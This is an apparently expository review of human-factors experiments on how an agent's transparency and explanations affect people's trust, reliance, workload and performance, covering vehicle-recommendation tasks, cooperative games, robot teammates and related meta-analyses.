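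People may also check more carefully when they expect errors. The 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which varied the Recommender's reliability, fits this idea. Participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the program was. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary, the fuller display helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable version and made them less likely to dismiss its good advice. It did not prevent people from accepting wrong advice from the highly reliable version.

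### Getting people to use the reasons

If people miss errors because they do not look closely, a reminder to look might help. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the same Australian group as the Recommender's designers, tested this in the vehicle task. Participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make decisions more accurate or increase the benefit of the fuller display. The fuller display again led to more accurate and faster decisions, lower workload and more trust.

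Another approach is to let people ask for the reasons when they want them, on the theory that they will study information they chose to see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. In their first experiment, 73 students chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions, although there was no penalty for choosing it, and 12 never chose it. The students chose it more often for missions they had rated difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. In the second experiment, 88 other students chose it on 43% of missions, and 21 never did.

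Letting people choose what to see did not lead to better decisions than either fixed display. In the first experiment, it also increased their reported workload, perhaps because choosing was itself a task.

More surprisingly, the fixed displays no longer differed in accuracy overall. In the first experiment, hit rates rose from 88% with the sparser display to 92% with the fuller one. c moved from −0.30 to −0.48, meaning people were more willing to agree with the advice, but d′ did not change significantly, so they were not detectably better at judging it. Tatasciore and colleagues wondered whether this was because participants had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, or because the two displays alternated unpredictably. For the second experiment they removed the preview and showed each display in a separate block, but the improvement in accuracy did not return. Chance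 is a less likely explanation than it would be for a small study, because with 73 participants the design had a 95% probability of detecting an effect as large as the average in the group's earlier work.

The benefit may depend on who uses the display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) tested participants on the vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. It also measured their attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. Transparency made decisions more accurate only for people with higher attention control, a difference that an average over all participants would hide. This could also help explain why similar experiments produce different results, since some samples of students may include more people who can use the extra information.

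Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment raises doubts about how people use the reasons they are given. The researchers gave separate groups no, medium or high amounts of extra information about the vehicles, and every participant did some missions with a recommendation and some without. When participants had no recommendation, they scrutinised the information more and were better at telling whether it was accurate. Yet the information made their choice of vehicle significantly more accurate only when it came with a recommendation.

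If transparency worked mainly by helping people find mistakes in the reasoning, the information should have been most useful when they examined it most carefully. People may instead form a rough opinion of the recommendation first and then use the display to confirm it. This would make them quicker to accept good advice but little better at detecting errors, which is the usual pattern in the vehicle experiments. Gegoff and colleagues did not test this explanation.

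People can also learn about an agent's reasoning before they start work. In the first experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an imperfect automated aid. Some were told in the instructions which features of the situation the aid considered. They followed its advice more often and performed better than the others. Explaining the aid beforehand takes no time during the task and adds nothing to the screen. However, it cannot reveal a mistake in a particular recommendation, so any improvement must come from a better general idea of when to follow the aid, or just from following it more.

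Explanations can help people resist an AI's wrong advice, but they can also make people more likely to follow it. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, had 200 people classify prices online with the help of an AI model, which explained its answers to some of them. The explanations directly reduced the harm from wrong advice. But people who saw them also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but not the attitudes, so the evidence that explanations changed people's attitudes is stronger than the evidence that those attitudes caused the mistakes.

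### Monitoring without a decision

Participants in all of these experiments had something to decide. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students had the more passive job of tracking the condition and activities of a simulated robot vehicle travelling with a group of soldiers. They did not approve its actions or choose its route.

The participants worked in three groups of 15. The first group saw four icons for the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned from green to yellow to red as these deteriorated. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map marking good and bad areas for terrain, communications and shelling, which showed what was affecting the robot. The third group also saw what condition the robot was likely to finish in and which zones were uncertain.

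Boyce and colleagues measured trust before and after the task with 11 statements adapted from the Jian questionnaire, scored from 11 to 77 in total. The average rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. The overall pattern was just significant (p = 0.045), but none of the differences between individual groups was. A second trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. The groups' starting averages were also almost seven points apart, about twice the second group's increase, even though the displays could not yet have had much effect. The result is weak evidence that reasons raised trust, and even weaker evidence that forecasts cancelled the effect.

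The students' awareness of the situation hardly differed either. On questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, they scored 78%, 78% and 76%. They differed much more on why the robot's condition had deteriorated, scoring 31%, 86% and 79%. But the first group's display did not contain the answer, so Boyce and colleagues excluded this question from the main comparison. The result shows that people can read a reason from a display when it is there. The students who also saw forecasts did no better than those who saw only the zones.

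The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, because with 15 people in each group, a conventional test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. Selkowitz and colleagues did find benefits in a 2016 experiment with the same kind of robot. According to Bhaskara, showing the robot's reasoning increased trust, and showing reasoning and forecasts together improved situation awareness, but that improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty.

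### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments in 2022 and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored an agent, as the students did with the robot squad member. In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 81 studies. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite both papers as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without requiring more time or effort.

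Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She found 46 randomised experiments that compared more disclosure with less in situations with some uncertainty and risk. Thirty of them measured task performance, but many did not report enough detail for a meta-analysis. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she combined ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

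This does not mean that transparency has no effect. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one study to another. If k studies have an average effect m, the true effects have a standard deviation τ, and each study has a sampling error s, then the standard error of the average is

SE = √((τ² + s²) / k).

Take ten invented studies with an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, τ = 0.4 and s = 0.25. SE is then 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.04 to 0.54. A reviewer could not rule out an average of zero, although the best estimate is a small benefit. A designer who wants to know what will happen with a new system needs the prediction interval, which also allows for the variation between studies:

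m ± 2.31 × √(τ² + SE²).

The multiplier for ten studies is 2.31. The interval here runs from about −0.73 to 1.23, so the next system might do considerable harm or bring a very large benefit. Reviewers could fairly describe such results as a positive trend or as showing no reliable average effect.

The reviews also covered different evidence. Rajabiyazdi grouped experiments by how many types of information they added, so that she would not average the effects of one extra fact and a whole new display. In her comparison of the reviews, she lists no such grouping for the 81 studies that Sargent and colleagues reviewed. Including more studies makes an average more precise, but the average is harder to interpret if "transparency" means something different in each study. Her stricter rules left fewer studies, so her answer is less certain. When she presented the results, she had not yet assessed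 the quality of the studies or the risk that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished. She also had not combined the 38 experiments that measured trust, so her analysis cannot show whether transparency raises trust.

Her doubts came partly from her own experiment, in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts of a hydraulic system with the help of a machine-learning aid. The students saw the aid's reasoning as a graph of the most important measurements, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. But with so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

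Tatasciore and colleagues took the opposite approach and combined only their own group's experiments with the vehicle task. Across these experiments, the fuller display improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust, even though the two newest experiments had found no gain in accuracy. Because the task and displays varied so little, an effect was easier to detect. The result is good evidence about students choosing between two vehicles with this kind of display. Rajabiyazdi's finding concerns whether the benefit carries over to other tasks and kinds of disclosure, so the two do not conflict.

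*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of explanations for AI advice in general, found that people given advice with explanations performed better on average than people with no support. They performed only slightly better than people given the advice alone, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the explanations. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate.

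## Which explanations help people who work alongside an agent?

While an operator who supervises vehicles can read a recommendation and then decide, someone who shares a job with an agent has to read its explanations while doing their own part. Reading takes time away from that work, so an explanation can improve a person's understanding and still slow the team down.

### Building a house with an agent

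In Paleja and colleagues' first experiment, spectators understood the agent best when they saw its decision trees. In the second, first published in 2021, the researchers tested whether explanations also made a team faster. They had 30 people aged 18 to 23 build the 89-part Minecraft house themselves. The agent could not build, but it put any materials and tools it could spare into a shared chest.

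Each participant built the house with the agent three times, once with no explanation, once with the short phrases and once with the trees, in random order. The researchers told participants that they were meeting three different agents, but the program was the same each time. Half of the participants saw only how the agent chose its actions, while the other half also saw how it inferred what the participant was doing.

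Everyone had first built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues classed the 17 faster players as experts and the 13 slower ones as novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the phrases than with the trees or no explanation (both p < 0.05), and they were not significantly faster with the trees than with no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without (p < 0.05). Experts who also saw the agent's inferences about them were slower than those who saw only how it chose its own actions.

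Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful agent would do, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped. Participants had also received a list of everything the agent could do, so the explanations had less to add. They had to read the trees repeatedly because the agent switched to a new one in each of the five phases of the build.

The difference between novices and experts needs confirmation, because the researchers noticed the two clusters only when they analysed the data. The solo build came first, so the explanations cannot have affected who counted as a novice. But significant results from samples as small as 13 people tend to exaggerate the effect, and even the "novices" had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. If the difference is real, it could help explain why Wallkötter and colleagues found mixed results for efficiency, since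 the average effect of an explanation would depend on how many skilled players a study recruited.

Participants' opinions of the agent followed a different pattern from their build times. Both experts and novices found the agent more intelligent when they saw its trees than when they saw no explanation. They also felt closer to it, credited it with more of the traits of a good teammate and reported a better working alliance, meaning a stronger sense of working together towards a shared goal. The trees raised trust significantly only among people who did not see the agent's inferences about them. Ratings of how fluently the team worked did not differ significantly. A designer going by opinions would choose the trees, but to get the house built quickly they would give novices the phrases and experts no explanation.

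The agent in that experiment followed hand-written rules, but Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used an agent that had learned the cooking game Overcooked by playing with a copy of itself. Two players share a cramped kitchen, carry onions to a pot and serve the soup. At every time step the agent chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and then works out the moves. The explanation only names the subtask. Eight graduate students in a pilot test could not keep up with a new message at every time step, so the final version sent messages only at moments that mattered for coordination.

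The 38 participants each played four sessions with text messages, spoken messages or no messages. The messages made no significant difference to performance or workload, though people who received them tended to improve faster. Spoken messages, but not text messages, significantly weakened participants' sense of a bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect, but did not test, that speech led people to expect a real partner. The agent, however, has no plan beyond its current subtask and can drop that at the next time step, so it may announce one thing and do another. With about 13 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about one standard deviation, so it does not rule out a useful gain in performance.

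According to Fernandes and Sardinha, Wang and colleagues did improve coordination in the same game by displaying predictions of an agent's next moves. Predictions may help a partner more than labels for the current action, which is often visible anyway. But the two experiments used different agents and displays, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this.

### Showing people what the agent thinks they want

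People can also misjudge what an agent has understood about them. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested whether displaying the agent's beliefs about its partner's goal helps. In their game, the participant plays a worker who walks to one of four numbered stations. The agent plays a fetcher, which has to work out where the worker is heading and bring the matching tool there. The team does better when this takes fewer steps, so a good player chooses a short route that makes the destination easy to infer.

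The fetcher gives each station a probability of being the worker's goal. When the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It treats a station as the goal once its probability passes 0.95. Suppose only two stations are still plausible, each with a probability of 0.5, and the worker steps away from one. That station's probability falls to 0.025, and rescaling raises the other's to 0.5 / 0.525 = 0.952, so the fetcher treats that other station as the goal after a single step.

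The researchers recruited 313 people online and analysed data from 279. One group never saw the fetcher's beliefs about which stations were possible, another always saw them, and a third could click a button to see them. Everyone played each of four scenarios three times.

The display had no detectable effect on the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928) or rated workload (p = 0.235). With about 93 people per group, a two-group test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation more than 90% of the time, so the study is unlikely to have missed a moderate benefit. The display may have given players little new information, because they could often tell from the fetcher's movements what it had concluded.

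Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing these beliefs nevertheless made the collaboration feel better, but the evidence is thin. Scores on the satisfaction questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.11). The conclusion comes from written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author then checked. Among people who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36% described being confused by its behaviour. Among those who always saw them, 49% mentioned deliberately trying to influence it, for example by coaxing it towards the right toolbox. These answers suggest that the display changed how people thought about the game, but they don't show that it improved their experience.

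Amitai and colleagues cite two experiments from 2023, one by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues and one by Le Guillou and colleagues. In both, people trusted an agent or robot more when it communicated its intentions, but performance did not improve significantly.

### Seven explanations compared with none

Most experiments test one or two kinds of explanation, so when their results differ, the cause may be the task or the agent rather than the explanation. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds on the same task. The 286 participants, recruited online, read short paragraphs about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about those people's preferences, plans or past actions. For each question, a virtual agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer. In the main part of the experiment, its suggestion was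 wrong on five of the 14 questions, and the explanation then supported the wrong answer.

Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout, or none. Afterwards they rated 30 statements about how well they understood and could use the agent's explanations and suggestions, giving a total score between 30 and 210. They also completed the Jian trust questionnaire. The table shows the average scores.

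| Explanation | What people saw | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to be right | 177 | 64.7 |
| Cases | Three similar examples with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Natural language | A sentence naming the most relevant fact | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each fact | 167 | 61.8 |
| Expert votes | A sentence on how many experts chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
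| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | The suggestion alone | 158 | 63.1 |
| Confidence scores | A table with the probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated the confidence scores as significantly less explainable than every other kind of explanation. Only the counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. Form mattered as well as content, since people rated percentages much more highly in a sentence about expert votes than in a table of probabilities.

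Silva and colleagues did not find that any of this carried over to what people did. There were no significant differences between the groups in trust, accuracy, time taken or how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether it was right or wrong. But the groups had only about 36 people each, so comparing two of them would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation nearly half the time. The experiment is therefore evidence that no kind of explanation had a large effect, but weaker evidence that all kinds are equally useful.

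Across all participants, people who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.56) and answered slightly more questions correctly (0.15). These correlations do not establish that explainability improves performance, although Silva and colleagues take them as a sign that it does. When the researchers changed the explanations, ratings of explainability changed, but trust and accuracy did not detectably change. The correlations may instead arise because some people give favourable ratings on every questionnaire, or because people who found the questions easy also found the explanations easy.

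The researchers and pilot participants wrote and checked the explanations, so the study did not test whether a real system could generate good ones. The agent appeared as a robot but only gave advice. Participants never had to coordinate their actions with it or read an explanation while something else was happening.

### Why this and not that?

A contrastive explanation compares what the agent did with something else it could have done in the same situation, whereas a counterfactual changes the situation. People often have such an alternative, called a foil, in mind when they ask why. For example, an operator who asks why the Recommender chose the boat usually wants to know why it didn't choose the drone.

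Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, developed a method of answering such questions for agents that choose actions based on beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The program stores the goals and the possible ways of achieving them as a tree. To explain an action, it searches the tree for the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, and the options that were unavailable or less preferred.

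In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with its own staff card or a colleague's, better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or the best coffee from a shop if it has money. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
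- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only the second and fifth parts of the explanation remain. The other four would also be true if it had borrowed a card, so they cannot explain the choice. The method removes whatever the action has in common with the alternative, called the foil. If the question does not name a foil, the program considers every valid alternative and keeps any part that is relevant to at least one of them.

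Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one was.

He then tested the explanations on people, using three short scenarios about a search-and-rescue drone and three about a robot making pancakes. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read only what the system had done. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

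Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The choice of foil may partly explain these mixed results. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who had never thought of tossing the pancake might have wanted to know that it was ready.

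People who had read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who had read full ones. Their median ratings on a five-point scale were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042), though another passage in the paper gives the two medians for full explanations in the opposite order. People who had read no explanation fell in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either group.

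In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Yet in the same two scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation in a side-by-side comparison. Such preferences can thus be a poor guide to how an explanation affects people. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations reduce trust and confidence. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told them what they already knew.

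There are several reasons for caution. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing 30 for failed attention checks and 27 because two measures of trust in the same system disagreed. If one kind of explanation made people answer less consistently, removing inconsistent responses could have made the groups less comparable. Contrastive explanations made people feel that they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, which could easily happen by chance in six tests. The experiment also included no untrustworthy system, so although the higher trust was appropriate here, contrastive explanations might have raised trust in a faulty robot just as much.

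Testing how well people predict what agents will do would help to settle whether such answers improve understanding as well as ratings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a 2025 paper on groups of agents that learn to work together, reports one such test. Its explanations answered "when", "why not" and "what" questions, and included how the agents depended on each other. People who read them predicted more accurately which tasks would happen than people who read explanations of a single agent's behaviour. The participants did not work with the agents.

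### When a robot leaves the agreed route

Explanations may matter most when an agent does something its partner did not expect. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 82 people, mostly university students, who went on a simulated military mission with a four-legged robot. Each participant followed close behind the robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, and counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs.

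In a training mission, the robot followed the agreed route across a bridge. In the real mission, it suddenly turned off towards a river that the participant could not yet see. The robot said nothing to half of the participants. The others heard spoken progress reports throughout, and the robot told them it had found a faster route "because the river had dried up". Half of the participants in each group then learned that the team had arrived two minutes early, and the rest learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed.

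Kox and colleagues measured how trustworthy the robot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, at four points in each mission. Trust fell after the silent turn but held steady after the explained one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points between the groups. The gap shrank to 0.8 by the end but was still significant. The mission's outcome had a larger effect. Once people knew it, those whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed.

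Whether the robot had explained itself made little difference to how much failure reduced trust or how much success raised it. The researchers had expected an explanation to soften the effect of failure. At the end, trust in a robot that had succeeded without explaining itself did not differ significantly from trust in one that had explained itself and failed.

The result is less reassuring if the goal is calibrated trust. In the failed missions, the robot's reason was wrong because the river had not fully dried up. Participants could not check this when the robot turned, but their trust held steady. An explanation can therefore preserve trust in a mistaken change of plan just as well as in a sensible one. The experiment also could not measure reliance, since participants had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it.

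Only the robot that explained itself spoke, so people may have responded to its voice instead of its reasons. Kox and colleagues point out that the same voice gave routine reports during training without affecting trust, which makes it unlikely that speech alone was responsible. But any remark at the moment of the turn might have reassured people, even one that gave no reason, such as "Moving to location: right turn". To test this, researchers would need a third group that heard only that remark.

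*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a comparison, because every player got a message from the robot. In the game, each of 38 people searched a burning building with a robot and called it for help when a fire was too big to fight alone. Halfway through, the robot refused to come. One group of 19 read only "I'm busy," while the other 19 read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both groups, the robot was in fact helping someone leave, out of the player's sight, and it came back after 30 seconds.

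The table shows average answers to the question of how much people trusted the robot at that moment, from 1 to 10.

| | "I'm busy" | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Here the explanation did not stop trust from falling at first, but it helped trust recover (p = 0.026 for the difference at the end). People may react more strongly to a refusal than to a change of route, since the robot on the military mission was still working on the task they had given it. The two messages also differed in tone, not only in the reasons they gave, and "I'm busy" is curt enough to annoy people.

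Participants also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and its results give less support to the claim that the explanation worked. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the group given no reason (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 points in the group given one (p = 0.09). The falls were nearly the same size, and although only the first was significant, and only just, that does not show that the groups differed. Webb and colleagues nevertheless take the result as further evidence that the explanation worked.

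It may also help if a robot acknowledges its own mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that after a planning failure, people rated a robot more favourably if it showed full awareness of the failure than if it showed none.

### Is understanding bought with workload?

Many researchers attribute the disappointing results for performance to the effort that explanations demand. A more detailed explanation can teach people more about the agent, but it also takes more of their limited attention. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tried to express this trade-off mathematically in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*.

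They studied explanations of an agent's reward function. Suppose that an agent earns a different reward on each square of a grid. An explanation could list every square, or it could divide the grid into a few regions and give people a rough idea of the reward in each. The information bottleneck method looks for the division that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

X is the full description of the situation (here, the square), Z is the simplified description in the explanation (the region), and Y is what the person needs to predict (the reward). I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. I(Y; Z) is the explanation's informativeness, or how much information the region gives about the reward. I(X; Z) is its complexity, or how much detail about the square it retains.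 A higher β penalises complexity more, which favours simpler explanations.

The table compares five ways of describing an invented grid with eight equally likely squares. Two squares have a reward of −1, two of −0.5, two of 0.5 and two of 1. The last column gives the distortion, which is the average squared error of someone who makes the best possible prediction from the region alone.

| Regions | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Distortion |
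|---|---|---|---|
| One region for the whole grid | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Two regions, low and high rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Two regions, each with all four rewards | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Four regions, one for each reward | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Eight regions, one for each square | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With β = 0.5, the four regions score 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Listing all eight squares scores only 0.5, because the third bit adds complexity without revealing anything more about the reward. Dividing the grid into two badly chosen regions scores −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for leaving it undivided. If β is above 1, each bit of complexity subtracts more from the score than it can add, so giving no explanation scores best.

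A designer can also set a limit on complexity and then choose the explanation with the least distortion within that limit. If users can cope with only one bit, the best choice is to divide the grid into low and high rewards, which removes 90% of the distortion. The limit could be higher for someone with more time or fewer other tasks.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether the formula's terms, which describe explanations, relate to how people respond to them. They expected understanding to fall as distortion rose, and workload to rise with complexity. In one experiment, they analysed data from 45 people who saw heat maps of a 25-square grid divided into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward. Others grouped them by position, which increased distortion without making the map more complex. Rewards changed smoothly from square to square in one grid and were random in another.

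A second experiment, again with data from 45 people, used colours instead of squares. The reward changed with the amount of blue in the colour, either smoothly or in jumps.

The researchers measured understanding in two ways. Participants ranked features of the reward function by importance, and the researchers compared their ranking with the true one. Participants also drew the path through a grid that they thought would earn the most. The score for a path was

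1 − (R<sub>best</sub> − R<sub>person</sub>) / (R<sub>best</sub> − R<sub>worst</sub>),

where R is the total reward of the best possible path, the person's path or the worst possible path. If the best path earns 6 points, the worst −4 and the person's path 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For workload, participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire with six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

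| Correlation | Random grid | Smooth grid | Colours, smooth | Colours, jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.68 | −0.63 | not significant | not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

Distortion and understanding were strongly linked in the grids, partly because people doing the ranking task had to report what the map showed. If a map hides the differences between rewards, nobody can rank them correctly. The path scores are a more demanding test because participants had to use what they had learned. With the colours, they first had to look up each colour on a separate chart, and some found the best path by guessing. Distortion then no longer predicted how well they did.

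The evidence on workload is weaker, since complexity was significantly related to workload in only one of the four cases. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two cases in each experiment and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others, the relationship was significant in both experiments. More complex explanations therefore probably feel like more work, but the effect is modest. Participants also had no time limit and no other task, so the experiments cannot show whether the extra effort would harm teamwork.

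In the team experiments, the same questionnaire has mostly not detected an increase in workload. Kox and colleagues found no difference in rated workload between people with the silent robot and people with the talkative one, and both groups counted the barrels about equally well. Amitai and colleagues also found no difference in workload. Paleja and colleagues did not report a significant difference in workload on the questionnaire, even though explanations slowed the experts down.

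People may not have noticed that the explanations burdened them, or the questionnaire may have missed it. Amitai and colleagues suggest that explanations could overload people briefly, which would hardly affect a rating given at the end. An expert builder who loses a few seconds each time the display changes could finish late without feeling overworked. Researchers could check for these delays by recording where people look and how long they pause after each message.

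## How did transparency change a game played by one person and two agents?

In most of the team experiments so far, the person and the agent had the same goal. But teammates can have their own interests, and people then have to judge whether a partner will do its share. *Effects of Agents’ Transparency on Teamwork* (Tulli, Correia and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a computer game in which one person and two virtual agents could each work for the team or for themselves. In some games the agents disclosed their strategies. The researchers predicted that people would then cooperate more, trust the agents more, identify more with the team, and find the agents more likeable and human-like.

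### The album game

The game, For The Record, is a kind of public goods game. In the basic version, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and gives everyone an equal share, whatever they put in. Suppose three people play and the organiser doubles the pot. Every player then gets back two-thirds of a coin for each coin contributed, so contributing a coin costs the giver a third of a coin but makes the group one coin richer. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing and sharing what the others put in, which economists call free-riding.

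In *For The Record*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) recast this conflict as the career of a band. The three players are musicians who release five albums, one per round. Each player has two skills, instrument and marketing. To make an album, each player rolls as many six-sided dice as they have instrument points, and their combined total is the album's value. Two 20-sided dice set the market value for each of the first three albums, and three set it for each of the last two. An album succeeds if its value is at least as high as the market value. The band loses if three albums fail.

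Before every album except the first, each player adds one point to one skill. An instrument point gives the player one more die for every later album, so choosing it counts as cooperating. A marketing point gives the player one more die for private profit when an album succeeds, so choosing it counts as defecting. Each player makes this choice four times.

In a 2019 experiment with robots, which Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, in *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, ran with the same game, everyone began with one instrument point and no marketing points. From that start, fair dice would produce these averages:

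| Album | Market value | Album value if all three always cooperate | If one player never cooperates | If nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 31.5 | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 31.5 | 42 | 31.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 10.5 |

A single free-rider weakens every later album, but the band can still expect to beat the market by the end, and the free-rider then collects more than the others. If all three players free-ride, the band has little chance of winning. In the robot experiment, the players forfeited all their profit if the band lost.

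Tulli and colleagues did not use fair dice. They fixed the results so that the band always won.

### What the agents disclosed

Both agents in a team followed the same strategy, which was one of three.

| Strategy | When the agents improved their instrument skill | What the transparent agents announced |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Always | That they always planned to improve the instrument |
| Individualistic | Only after an album had failed | That they would improve the instrument only after a failure and marketing only after a success |
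| Tit for tat | Only when the player did so | That they would improve each skill only when the player improved the same one |

The agents communicated through text in speech bubbles, and all of them made small talk about the game, such as remarks on a lucky roll. Before improving a skill, a transparent cooperative agent might announce, "My plan is to always improve the instrument," while a non-transparent agent announced only which skill it was about to improve. The researchers kept these bubbles on screen for twice the normal reading time, or four to five seconds for an eight-word sentence.

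Tulli and colleagues describe the transparent sentences as covering all three SAT levels, but the sentences don't include the reason for the strategy, its chance of success or any uncertainty, so they go little beyond level 1. The experiment compared transparent agents, which disclosed a general plan, with non-transparent agents, which disclosed only their current move.

How much the plan added to what a player could infer depended on the agents' strategy. If the agents announced an instrument upgrade round after round, the player could easily guess that they would do so again. The individualistic strategy was harder to work out, because the player had to connect each choice with the success of the previous album and had only four choices to go on. A player who always cooperated with tit-for-tat agents saw them always cooperate too, and could not discover that their help was conditional.

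### Measuring a player's view of the team

The researchers recruited 120 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 20 for each combination of strategy and transparency. Participants spent about 15 minutes on a tutorial, 15 on the game and 10 on a questionnaire, and earned $4. The researchers measured cooperation by how many of their four points participants put into the instrument skill, and took the other measures from the questionnaire.

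Participants rated seven statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements came from a 2004 study by Allen and Bergin of university teams whose members worked in the same place or far apart. They concern the group as a whole, so a low score could reflect distrust of one agent or both.

For team identification, Tulli and colleagues used a scale that the psychologist Colin Leach and colleagues published in 2008. It divides a person's tie to a group into five components:

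- Solidarity: feeling a bond with the group and a commitment to it.
- Satisfaction: being glad to belong.
- Centrality: regarding membership as an important part of who one is.
- Self-stereotyping: seeing oneself as similar to the typical member.
- In-group homogeneity: seeing the members as similar to each other.

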